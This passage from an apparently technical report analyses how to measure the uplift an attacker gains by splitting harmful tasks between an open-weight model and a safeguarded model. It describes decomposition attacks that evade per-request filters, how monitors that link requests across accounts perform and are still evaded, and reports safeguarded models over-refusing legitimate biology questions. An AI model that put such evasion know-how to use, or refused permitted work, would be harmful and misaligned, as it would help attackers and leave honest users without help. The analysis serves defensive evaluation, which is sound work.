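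The difficulty filter raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. It keeps questions that the weak models answer differently from the key, and their answers may differ because the key is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 24 of the 1,227 refused questions (about 2 percent) had a wrong key. If the weak models answered differently from the key on half of those, 12 would pass the filter and make up nearly a quarter of the final fifty. An attack scored as successful on those questions would have given the attacker false information.

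Another problem is that the panel used to set the answer key included models from the same families as some that were later tested. The final set contains only questions on which a Qwen3 model chose the official answer, and Qwen3-235B had the highest baseline and the lowest uplift of the four larger open models. Brown and colleagues do not specify which version of Qwen3 was on the panel, but Qwen3-235B would have an advantage even if it was only a close relative. GPT-4.1's place on the panel may likewise have favoured OpenAI's models, which would raise the measured uplift.

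Two of the three panel models also have open weights. Brown and colleagues used them as helpful-only models, but an attacker could have downloaded them too. The procedure therefore selected questions that the best open models of the time could probably answer, which limits the uplift measurable against those models. An evaluator testing a strong W should use a helpful-only version of a proprietary model to check that the items are answerable, and should keep every model under test off the panel. With only fifty items, specialists could also check the whole answer key by hand.

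### Filters that push the baseline down

A question passes only if W gets it wrong in at least four of five runs, so W cannot score above 20 percent on the passing questions in those runs, although blind guessing would give 25 percent. The evaluator therefore can't use those runs as the baseline and has to test W again after the selection. Some questions will also have passed by luck. A question that W answers correctly half the time still has about a 19 percent chance of meeting this rule.

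Fresh runs remove only part of the bias, because the selection targeted particular models' weaknesses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compares model rankings before and after this kind of filtering. A tested model's rank never improved when it and the filter derived from the same original model, and the paper concludes that such sets can be unfairly hard for models related to the filter.

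A newer experiment outside misuse shows how large the effect can be. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges and showed models only the four answer options. Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) still chose correctly 38 percent of the time. Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku got right in at least five of eight attempts. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20 percent, below chance. GPT-5.6 (2026), which was not used to select the items, scored 52 percent on them, also without seeing the questions.

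The biology benchmark shows a similar pattern. Qwen2.5-7B helped filter the questions, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B did far better on them. The agent benchmark of Kothamasu and colleagues also shows this pattern. The altered Llama 3.1 8B failed every whole task, but Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 16 percent. The model used to filter the items should therefore not also be used as the baseline.

Ovcharov's method is also a useful check on any multiple-choice misuse test. The evaluator hides the questions and runs W alone on the options. If W scores well above chance (25 percent), the wording of the options gives some answers away, and the baseline partly reflects skill at spotting plausible options. The evaluator should shuffle the options, because a model that tends to choose the first one will score above chance if the correct answer is often first. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option on 92 percent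 of the items in Ovcharov's test and scored slightly above chance for that reason alone.

### How many items a test needs

The number of items depends on the smallest uplift that would matter. Suppose W completes 70 percent of tasks alone and the evaluator wants to know whether adding S raises this to 80 percent. A common standard is 80 percent power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and separate items for each condition, the number of items per condition is:

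n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, includes this type of calculation. By the same formula, a test with 50 items per condition can reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more. For a test with 15 items, like the cybersecurity set, the gap must be at least about 44 points.

At the yield Brown and colleagues report, a set of 290 questions would require about 28,000 candidates by the count in their main text, or 43,500 by the count in their appendix. An evaluator can use fewer questions by giving the same ones to W alone and to the pair, then analysing the difference on each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this reduces the uncertainty whenever the two sets of scores are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the example above needs about 150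 questions instead of 290. The reduction may be smaller on a heavily filtered set, because if W fails nearly every question, its scores hardly vary and the evaluator can learn little from them about which questions are easy.

Detecting a small uplift still takes many questions. In an example Miller considers reasonable, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. Few misuse tests could reach that size with items that meet all three conditions, but test designers can still state in advance how large an uplift their test could miss.

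Asking each question several times reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck involved in choosing those particular questions. Miller warns against treating repeated answers as if they came from new questions. Brown and colleagues report GPT-5's score as 50.6 percent with a margin of 2.2 points. If that margin is a standard error, it would fit about 500 independent answers, but the benchmark has only 50 questions. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, the standard error should be between 4 and 5 points. With an error that large, the 26-point uplift would still be clear, but the gap of less than five points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be due to chance.

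The reported uplift for Qwen3-235B is zero, with a margin of 6 points. If that margin is also a standard error, the 95 percent interval runs from about −12 to +12, and properly accounting for the choice of questions might widen it. The data are therefore compatible with an uplift of 10 points as well as with none.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error on one reading test up to three times as large. The biology questions may form such groups, since GPT-4.1 wrote many of them from a limited set of topics. Removing the seven most similar questions helps, but an evaluator should also record which original question or topic each item came from and account for this grouping in the analysis.

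When W solves nothing, the usual formula for a confidence interval gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that even with 100 items, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred items, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. If W fails all of 50 items, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 7 percent. For the altered Llama's 253 failures in the agent benchmark, the upper end is 1.5 percent.

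### Restricting access to the items

A good misuse item is harmful and hard to answer, which makes it risky to publish. Brown and colleagues withheld the full set but give access to researchers who apply. Applicants must describe their purpose, background and data security, and confirm that they will not share the material. Kothamasu and colleagues also chose gated access with terms of use.

The answers need at least as much protection as the questions, because the record of a successful run contains a harmful question, the sub-questions that the safeguarded model was willing to answer, and a correct answer assembled from its responses. The evaluator should store these records under the same restrictions as the questions. The evaluator should also give providers advance notice of the test. Otherwise, a provider might close the account halfway through, and any later refusals would not reflect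 the model's normal behaviour.

The test items also need to stay secret for the measurement to be accurate. If they leak into an open model's training data, the model's baseline score rises and the measured uplift falls, even though the model may be no more useful for any other harmful task. Brown and colleagues also used the test set to evaluate monitoring of users, and a monitor trained on leaked items would look better than it is.

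Restricting access makes it hard for outsiders to find errors in the answer key or the filtering. Ding offers a partial solution: he published the results for every question and run without the question text, so that others could repeat the statistical analysis. A misuse evaluator could similarly publish an anonymous number for each item, its broad topic, and whether W, S, the helpful-only model and the pair each got it right. Together with the number of candidates left after each filter, these data would let readers recalculate the uplift against a different baseline without seeing any harmful questions.

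## Modelling what the provider can see and stop

The provider of the safeguarded model can close the attacker's account at any time, leaving the attacker with only the open-weight model. Brown and colleagues measured uplift and detection in separate experiments, so their uplift figures apply to an attacker who is sometimes refused but never banned. To complete the threat model, the evaluator has to add a defender and state what it sees, how it decides and when it acts.

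A monitor lowers uplift only if it stops the attacker before S has contributed anything useful. Take again the invented case in which W alone completes 10 percent of tasks and the pair completes 45 percent. If the provider closes the account in time in 60 percent of attacks, the attacker has to fall back on W for those, and the overall success rate is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 45 = 24 percent

The uplift falls from 35 percentage points to 14. Even a perfect monitor would leave the 10 percent, because the provider cannot switch off the open model. The calculation assumes that the attacks the monitor stops are no easier or harder than the rest.

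### What the provider sees

The provider of S sees whatever passes through its own computers, and it can link this to an account.

| Stage of the attack | What the provider of S can see |
|---|---|
| The attacker splits the task with W | Nothing |
| The attacker sends parts of the task to S | The text and time of each request, and the account that sent it |
| S responds | Its answers, and any commands it issues to tools |
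| The attacker sends other parts to another company's model | Nothing, unless that company shares it |
| W assembles the result | Nothing |
| The attacker uses the result | Nothing, unless a victim or the police report it |

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this view in an experiment. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (2025) directed copies of GPT-5.2 (2025) through difficult hacking exercises that gpt-oss-120b could not solve alone. The monitor had access only to the GPT-5.2 conversations, none of which contained the whole task. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

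Brown and colleagues added a defender to the threat model. The defender tries to block attackers without disturbing most honest users. If it only had to block attackers, the provider could stop every attack by refusing everyone.

### Filters that judge one request

A per-request filter scores each request on how harmful it looks and blocks those above a threshold. The score depends only on the request's text, so a threshold strict enough to stop a decomposition attack also blocks honest users who send the same requests.

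Brown and colleagues tested how well filters could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmful prompts were parts of their refused biology questions, and the harmless ones were parts of questions from WMDP, an older set that safeguarded models answer freely. They scored each filter by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of harmful prompts the filter catches against the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect filter has an AUC of 1.

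| Detector (both models from 2024) | What it reads | AUC on jailbreaks | AUC on decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | One prompt | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on these attacks | One prompt | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on these attacks | A user's most suspicious prompts | – | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One prompt | – | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | A user's most suspicious prompts | – | 0.86 |

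The released filter was only slightly better than guessing at detecting decomposition. Training it on a fifth of the prompts generated by the attack helped, but a provider facing a new attack would have no such examples.

An AUC of 0.76 is also less useful than it sounds. When one prompt in ten was harmful and the threshold was set to catch 90 percent of harmful prompts, only 15.6 percent of the per-prompt filter's flags were correct. Among 1,000 prompts, that means 90 correct flags and about 487 wrong ones, so the filter flagged more than half of the 900 harmless prompts. The "FPR" column in the original table gives the share of flags that are wrong, whereas a false-positive rate normally means the share of harmless items that get flagged. The two can differ greatly when attacks are rare.

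### Monitors that read requests together

The stateful monitor of Brown and colleagues keeps a list, for each user, of up to 30 prompts that the trained filter scored highest. When a new request arrives, a second model reads the list, starting with the most suspicious prompt, and classifies the user as harmful or harmless. If the user is classified as harmful, the provider refuses everything they send afterwards. The check takes one extra model call, and a suspicious prompt can stay on the list long after the user sent it.

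Reading a user's prompts together raised the small model's AUC by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the larger model. Seeing all the prompts is therefore of little use to a model that can't reason about how they fit together. Current models might do better than these two. The users were simulated, with 10 to 400 prompts each, and even the harmless users asked about hazardous biology. Real providers would find it easier to tell attackers from ordinary customers, but probably just as hard to tell them from biologists.

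The list also works only if harmful parts look at least slightly more suspicious than a user's other requests. *Magnet* (2026) suggests relying less on signs of intent and more on tracking what the system has produced for a user over time. This suits the two-model case, where the attacker's intent may appear only in the requests to W. But an honest specialist accumulates much the same material, so the provider would still need another way to tell attackers from specialists.

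Brown, Bhargav and colleagues extended monitoring from one user's history to many accounts. Their system scores each conversation, groups it with similar ones from other accounts, and sends a group to a second model only when enough suspicion has built up. It added almost no delay to about 99 percent of traffic. To test the system, the researchers hid multi-conversation attack campaigns in honest traffic and compared it with a standard monitor that also used GPT-4.1 mini (2025).

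| Honest conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new system also caught attacks about 30 percent earlier. Its advantage narrowed as the volume of honest traffic became very large, which is a serious limitation because a real provider has far more than 100 honest conversations for each attack. After a two-month exercise in which six people attacked the monitor, the researchers concluded that the monitor helps with distributed misuse but does not solve the problem, and that a determined attacker can still evade detection.

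Most of these tests use invented attacks. *FragBench* (2026) bases its attacks on 24 reports of real cyber incidents, although its honest users are still synthetic.

### Whether the flag comes in time

An AUC does not show when a monitor flagged a conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi measured this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), using conversations in which an agent carries out a split task. For each harmful conversation they marked a window, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell inside the window, and it could flag at most 10 percent of harmless conversations.

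One monitor, running on Gemma 4 26B (2026), read the whole conversation and judged the agent's latest action. Its AUC was 0.95 and it flagged 94 percent of the harmful conversations, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 43 percent. Across monitors that judged actions this way, that share ranged from 33 to 50 percent. A monitor that judged the intent behind all the messages had a slightly better AUC, 0.96, but flagged only 17 percent in time.

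Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. An early flag can still stop an attack, but it often fell on a preparatory step that caused no harm, which could hardly justify closing an account. When Pramod and colleagues altered the conversations so that the agent refused at the first harmful step, the action-judging monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of them on most models, even though no harm occurred.

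The 0.95 doesn't mean that monitoring has improved since Brown and colleagues' 0.86, because the tasks are different. Here the monitor sees one complete conversation, including the harmful act. In a two-model attack, W may carry out that act on a private machine, so the record at S's provider may contain no harmful step. The conversations are also artificial, since a single Gemma model wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools, and language models marked where the harm began.

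### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a monitor catches 80 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. A provider with a million users has 100 attackers and 999,900 honest users. The monitor flags 80 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so the share of flags that are right is:

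80 / (80 + 9,999) = 0.8 percent

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one honest user in 12,500.

This problem does not show up in benchmarks because attacks make up so much of their data. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) uses about 1,100 sessions, roughly 1,000 of which contain no attack. On that mixture, a monitor with the same error rates would flag 80 attack sessions and 10 harmless ones, so 89 percent of its flags would be right. The AUC would not reveal the difference either, because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

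The monitor of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues shows the effect at a milder ratio, with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 honest ones. Refusing 1.47 percent of the honest ones means about 400 wrong refusals, so even if the monitor had caught every attack conversation, about three-fifths of its refusals would have been mistakes. The 1.47 percent rate is per conversation, but a ban applies to a person, who may hold many conversations. If the errors were independent, an honest user who held 50 conversations would have about an even chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

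Looking at a user's whole history makes flags more accurate. At the threshold that caught 90 percent of attacks, between 13 and 19 percent of flags from Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor were correct, however rare the harmful prompts were. When one prompt in 400 was harmful, about 0.4 percent of the per-prompt filter's flags were correct. But most of the stateful monitor's flags were wrong, and attackers in the simulation were far more common than one user in 10,000.

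A provider can also apply the monitor to a smaller group of users. If all the attackers in the example were among the 1 percent of users who ask about one sensitive subject, 1 in 100 users in that group would be an attacker, and 45 percent of flags would be right. But all the false flags would fall on the honest people in that group.

The provider's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the error rate. Closing 10,079 accounts to stop 80 attackers would be indefensible. Staff could review each account for 15 minutes, which would take about 2,500 hours in total, and a large company could afford that. Asking flagged users to prove their identity would cost less but would inconvenience nearly 10,000 honest people.

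The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) points out that estimating how common such attacks are would require sensitive logs that outside researchers do not have. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, about 7 percent of the flags in the example would be correct.

### What safeguards cost honest users

Safeguards already hinder some scientists. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, July 2026) tested four models on legitimate questions from a public biology benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0 percent, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. The benchmark is designed to test for excessive refusals, so a working biologist might encounter fewer refusals. A company that builds a biology assistant on either Claude model can't undo these refusals, and any filter it adds can only restrict users further.

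The refusals were selective. In a later test with groups of questions on the same topic, the Opus model's own safeguards intervened 55 percentage points more often on sensitive questions than on harmless ones. Of the two extra filters that Mahato highlights, one narrowed this gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged. On 104 new pairs of questions, the filtered systems still treated the sensitive question more strictly, but neither met the target of restricting at most 20 percent of harmless ones. The upper confidence bounds on that share were 51.8 and 40.9 percent.

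Mahato did not measure whether any of this reduced the risk of biological harm. Refusals hinder a two-model attacker only if they withhold help that W could not supply. They may also lead honest scientists to move to an open model, where no provider can monitor anyone.

Stateful monitoring also affects privacy because the provider has to store and search users' requests. These may include medical questions, unpublished research or a company's code, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists consent, length of storage, access to the records and outside auditing among the issues a provider would have to settle. If the monitor also compares accounts, a stranger's requests can make a user look suspicious. Keeping only the highest-scoring prompts would reduce the amount stored, but those are likely to be the most sensitive.

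### Identity checks, vetted access and shared signals

Stateful monitoring depends on knowing which requests come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies without a reliable way to link requests, and none stopped the attacks while keeping wrongful blocks within set limits.

Brown and colleagues accept that their monitor depends on a stable identity. They suggest that providers make disposable accounts harder to obtain, for example by verifying identity or payment details, but leave the design of identity checks to others. Banks in many countries must already check who their customers are, and a provider could in future rely on those checks to identify who is behind an account. Brown and colleagues also note that Anthropic responded to the 2025 espionage campaign partly by banning the accounts involved,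 so action against accounts can work even against a capable group.

An identity check shows who someone is but not what they intend. It would exclude some people who lack accepted documents, deter others who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and give the provider more personal data to protect. A real name helps most when investigators are looking for the attacker afterwards, though it may also deter people who fear being caught.

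Vetted access adds a check on users' purpose. The provider offers its most capable or least restricted model only to people or organisations it has approved. This could help the scientists in Mahato's study, because a provider could relax its filters for a known laboratory and keep them strict for everyone else. It would also remove many honest specialists from the monitored group, so a larger share of the remaining flags would be correct.

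Providers now vet users of some cyber models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, require organisations to register. Identity checks for advanced science questions appear only to have been proposed so far, as in the study by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

Vetting tends to favour well-known institutions. An independent researcher or a small laboratory may have equally good reasons for access but no one to vouch for them. An approved user can also misuse the model or lose control of their account. The provider also has to decide which subjects need approval. If it chooses too few, an attacker may get the same help by asking about a related subject that doesn't need it, and if it chooses too many, ordinary students will need permission to do their coursework.

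The case for sharing signals is that each provider sees only part of an attacker's activity. Two companies may each handle half of a task and see nothing wrong with their half. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found large differences between companies' safeguards and warned that someone blocked by one model could look for another that will help. Companies could share details of banned accounts or descriptions of attack patterns, or compare suspicious requests directly.

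Anthropic and OpenAI already publish misuse reports that describe in general terms how attackers work. But these reports are slow to come out. For instance, Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it. Other companies need faster and more specific information to stop an attack in progress.

Faster sharing would also spread mistakes. In the base-rate example, a provider that passed on every flag would report about 125 honest users for each attacker, and those users could lose access to several services at once without knowing why. Companies should therefore share only cases that a person has confirmed, and give users a way to appeal. Even then, they would be exchanging customer data with competitors, which raises privacy and competition-law problems. Sharing descriptions of attack patterns carries less of this risk but does not identify the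 attacker.

An evaluator cannot know how well a provider will link a particular attacker's requests, so the practical approach is to run the test twice, once with all requests under a single verified account and once with no link between them, and to report both uplift figures along with the share of honest users the monitor would have blocked.

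## What a low uplift score means once open models catch up

A low uplift score looks like good news for the provider of the safeguarded model, but it can also mean that the open model has become dangerous by itself. In the six-step example, the open model completed each hard step 30 percent of the time. The safeguarded model answered half of those steps and raised the success of the whole attack from 7 to 29 percent. Suppose that a better open model completes the hard steps 80 percent of the time and nothing else changes. Alone, it succeeds in 52 percent of attempts:

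0.95⁴ × 0.80² = 0.521

The hard steps that the safeguarded model answers still succeed 90 percent of the time, so the average for a hard step is now 85 percent, and the pair succeeds in 59 percent of attempts:

0.95⁴ × 0.85² = 0.588

The uplift has fallen from 22 percentage points to 7, while total success has risen from 29 to 59 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other open models.

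| Open model's success on a hard step (%) | Whole attack, open model alone (%) | Whole attack, both models (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 29.3 | 22.0 |
| 60 | 29.3 | 45.8 | 16.5 |
| 80 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 6.7 |
| 90 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 0.0 |

Total success rises all the way down the table, but uplift rises and then falls. Uplift is 16.5 points both when the attack succeeds a sixth of the time and when it succeeds nearly half the time, so a reader who sees only the uplift can't tell these two situations apart.

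The same thing happens with real models. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, an attacker using GPT-5 scored 73 percent with Qwen3-235B and 51 percent with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, yet the measured uplift was zero with the larger Qwen model and about 26 points with the smaller one.

Uplift can also be low because the safeguards work, which is reassuring. If the safeguarded model in the original example had refused every hard step, the uplift would have been zero and the attack would have succeeded 7 percent of the time. An evaluator should therefore report the baseline and the total next to the uplift. The uplift is the risk that would disappear if the provider withdrew its model, and the total is the risk that everyone else has to prepare for.

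The baseline may also include earlier help from the safeguarded model. If somebody trained the open model on a safeguarded model's answers, as in an elicitation attack, part of the open model's 80 percent success rate came from the safeguarded model. In an uplift test run afterwards, the full 80 percent counts as the open model's own ability. If the version from before that training is still available, the evaluator can test it too.

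### Faster hardware

Brown and colleagues argue that their kind of test remains useful when open models are as capable as proprietary ones, because the attacker may still gain speed, tools or complementary strengths. They give reasons for all three but did not measure any of them separately.

Their argument about speed assumes the attacker already has an unrestricted copy of the weights the provider serves. The attacker's computer produces one token per second and the provider's produces 100. If an attempt takes 36,000 tokens, then in ten hours the attacker can make one attempt on their own computer or 100 through the provider. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would rise from 2 to 87 percent.

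Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B (2024) thirty tries at each of 500 mathematics problems, and 76 percent of the tries succeeded. If all the problems had been equally hard, thirty tries would have solved practically all of them. But the model never solved 45 of them, so going from one try to thirty raised the share of problems solved from 76 to 91 percent.

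Even that gain requires someone to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. When Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss (2025) answer biology questions several times and simply took the most common answer, the scores did not improve. Speed therefore helps most where the attacker can test each result.

Rented hardware removes the speed advantage if the attacker can pay for the same number of attempts before the deadline. Suppose a rented machine runs the model as fast as the provider does and costs $30 an hour. The 100 attempts then take ten hours and cost $300, which an attacker in the lowest of Zhang's money tiers can afford. Speed remains an advantage only in narrower cases, such as when the attacker needs results within minutes, lacks the skill to run a large model, or avoids renting because it leaves a payment record. A provider can also run hundreds of attempts at once, which would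 require many rented machines.

Models can run slowly even on a fast processor. Chen ran each model on a single Nvidia B300, a data-centre processor, and allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens. The 70B model spent 54 percent of its running time on the last 11 of 15,000 requests. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, slowed to about 1.2 answers per minute, and Chen stopped the run because it would have taken several more days. An attacker could set a shorter limit, but an evaluator's estimate of speed may be very inaccurate if it is based on a few typical answers.

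An attacker who uses the provider's service for speed is also exposed to the provider's monitoring. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of getting the account closed, an attacker who planned 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of losing the account before finishing. To measure the uplift from speed, an evaluator can give the attacker the same deadline and budget with and without the provider's service, and count the successes before the account is closed.

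### Search, private data and agent software

A proprietary model often comes with tools that a downloaded copy lacks. Brown and colleagues mention connections to other software, search over the provider's private data, and long-term memory. An attacker who gets help from the model can benefit from these tools without direct access to them.

A tool adds uplift only if the attacker can't get an equivalent elsewhere. Web search is easy to replace. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI work in which browsing substantially improved scores on tests of dangerous biology, but gpt-oss had learned to browse before its release. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product whose makers imply that it is built on the open model DeepSeek R1. Agent software, which tracks a plan and runs commands for the model, is also available for open models, although the provider's version may work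 better.

Private data is harder to replace. A provider might let its model search licensed journals or a company's internal documents, and an attacker could then receive an answer that no other model could give. This is plausible, but Brown and colleagues don't test it.

The baseline should include every tool the attacker could realistically obtain. Suppose W completes 40 percent of tasks with no tools, 55 percent with web search, and 60 percent when combined with S and all the provider's tools. The uplift is 20 points if the baseline is W without tools, but only 5 if it is W with web search.

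With the provider's cooperation, an evaluator can also separate the effect of the tools from that of the model by testing W and the helpful-only version of S, each with and without the provider's tools. If W does as well as the helpful-only model when both have the tools, the provider's advantage comes from the tools, not the weights. The provider could then reduce the uplift by limiting those tools to verified users, without retraining the model or making it refuse more questions.

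### Two models that fail on different tasks

Two equally capable models can still help an attacker more than one, if they fail on different tasks. Suppose that each solves 60 percent of tasks, and that the attacker tries both and can recognise a correct result. If their failures are independent, both fail on 16 percent of tasks and the attacker solves 84 percent. If they fail on exactly the same tasks, the second model adds nothing and the attacker solves 60 percent. Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation between their failures, ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for identical ones:

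share solved = 0.84 − 0.24 × ρ

For models that solve different shares of the tasks, p and q, the general formula is:

share solved = 1 − [(1 − p)(1 − q) + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))]

Recent studies have found values of ρ well above zero. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation was 0.46 on a mixture of mostly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set. With correlations from 0.38 to 0.65, two models that each solve 60 percent of tasks would together solve between 68 and 75 percent. The second model would add 8 to 15 percentage points, compared with 24 if failures were independent.

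Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. In Josef Chen's easier set, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. In the harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Several studies from 2026 compare the best single model with an ideal user who always picks a correct answer if any model in a group gives one. Josef Chen's paper does this for both sets of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* does it for fifteen models on legal questions, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* does it for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Teng-Ruei Chen combined Llama 70B with two Nvidia reasoning models from 2025, Nemotron Nano 9B v2 and Nemotron Super 49B v1.5.

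| Questions | Models | Best single model (%) | Best answer from any model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, mostly easy | 15 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Harder mixture (MMLU-Pro) | 15 | 85.0 | 97.0 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5 | 98.4 |
| Business cases (average score) | 3 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 3 | 96.1 | 98.0 |

The gains range from 2 to 12 points, but they overstate what an attacker with two models would get, because most of the groups had fifteen models and many of the questions were multiple-choice. On such questions, a large group is likely to include at least one lucky guess. When Josef Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on the same 12.7 percent, a larger share than the multiple-choice version had suggested.

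Part of the gain also comes from having a second try. Teng-Ruei Chen found that asking Nemotron Nano three times worked about as well as asking all three models once each. Before attributing the gain to a second model's complementary strengths, an evaluator should therefore compare that model with a second attempt by the first.

The gain also depends on how long the models can reason. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compared four models on school mathematics. With a small reasoning budget, an ideal choice among them beat the best single model by 16.9 points. With a budget sixteen times larger, the advantage was only 3.5 points, though it was still as high as 27.8 points on one of the other tests. An attacker limited to short runs may therefore gain more from a second model.

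### When the attacker cannot tell which answer is right

An attacker who can't check the results gains much less. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best model alone. Josef Chen tried to choose the best model for each question in advance. One trained program captured 9 percent of the possible gain, though that estimate is compatible with zero, and another made the results worse. When GPT-5-mini was asked to choose, it selected the best overall model every time and so gained nothing.

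Voting fails partly because models make the same mistakes. On the legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that such overlap grows with accuracy, even between different companies' models. If this trend continues, agreement between models will become weaker evidence of correctness as models improve.

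Suppose an attacker trusts any answer that two models agree on. Each model is right 60 percent of the time, their failures have a correlation of 0.4, and when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. About a quarter of the answers they agree on will then be wrong. An attacker who acts on one of these wrong answers may waste weeks on a plan that can't work.

Some questions have a wrong answer that almost any model is likely to choose, so these agreement rates do not measure how much two models have in common. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in 38 models. On their scale, 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Models share more mistakes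 than expected by chance, but the excess is modest, and choosing models that write differently seems to reduce it.

None of these studies used harmful tasks or refusals, so they measure complementary strengths only in general. Their methods also take one complete answer from one of the models. Josef Chen's upper limit on the gain applies only to such methods, so it doesn't cover decomposition, which builds a new answer from parts.

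Decomposition can work much better than trying both models on the whole task when their strengths lie in different steps. Suppose a task has two steps, and W succeeds at the first step 90 percent of the time and at the second 30 percent, while S does the reverse. Each model alone completes the whole task 27 percent of the time. Trying both on the whole task raises that to 47 percent if their failures are independent. Giving each model its better step raises it to 81 percent, if S does not refuse its step. An evaluator therefore needs to know how each model performs on each step, which can't be inferred from a correlation between whole-task scores.

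### When the unsafe model is the stronger one

Brown and colleagues also consider a reversed case, in which the strongest available model will do harmful work and the safeguarded model is weaker overall. In their example, the unsafe model has much more knowledge of the world, but the safeguarded one can reason more consistently over a long task. They argue that the attacker might still use the safeguarded model for the long parts, though they have not measured this either.

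The six-step example shows how it could work. Suppose that the open model completes one hard step 95 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. The safeguarded model, if it did not refuse, would complete them 20 and 90 percent of the time. With the easy steps unchanged, the open model alone succeeds in 31 percent of attacks, and the safeguarded model without its refusals would succeed in only 15 percent. But if the attacker can give the second hard step to the safeguarded model, the success rate becomes:

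0.95⁴ × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.696

The weaker model adds 39 points. Comparing the two models only on whole tasks would hide this gain, because the helpful-only version of S would score about 16 points below W, suggesting that the attacker had no use for it. When the two models score about the same, or S scores lower, the evaluator should compare them on each step before concluding that S adds nothing.

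The closest measurement suggests that such large gains may be uncommon. In Teng-Ruei Chen's tests, Nemotron Super, a modified Llama 70B model, succeeded on 96 percent of its attempts at mathematics problems, against 76 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The weaker model had the higher success rate on only 20 of the 500 problems. Choosing the better model for each problem would have beaten using the stronger model alone by only about half a percentage point. But the two models are closely related, the problems were not split into steps, and 96 percent leaves little room for improvement. A safeguarded model from another company, used on a long task with varied steps, could add more.

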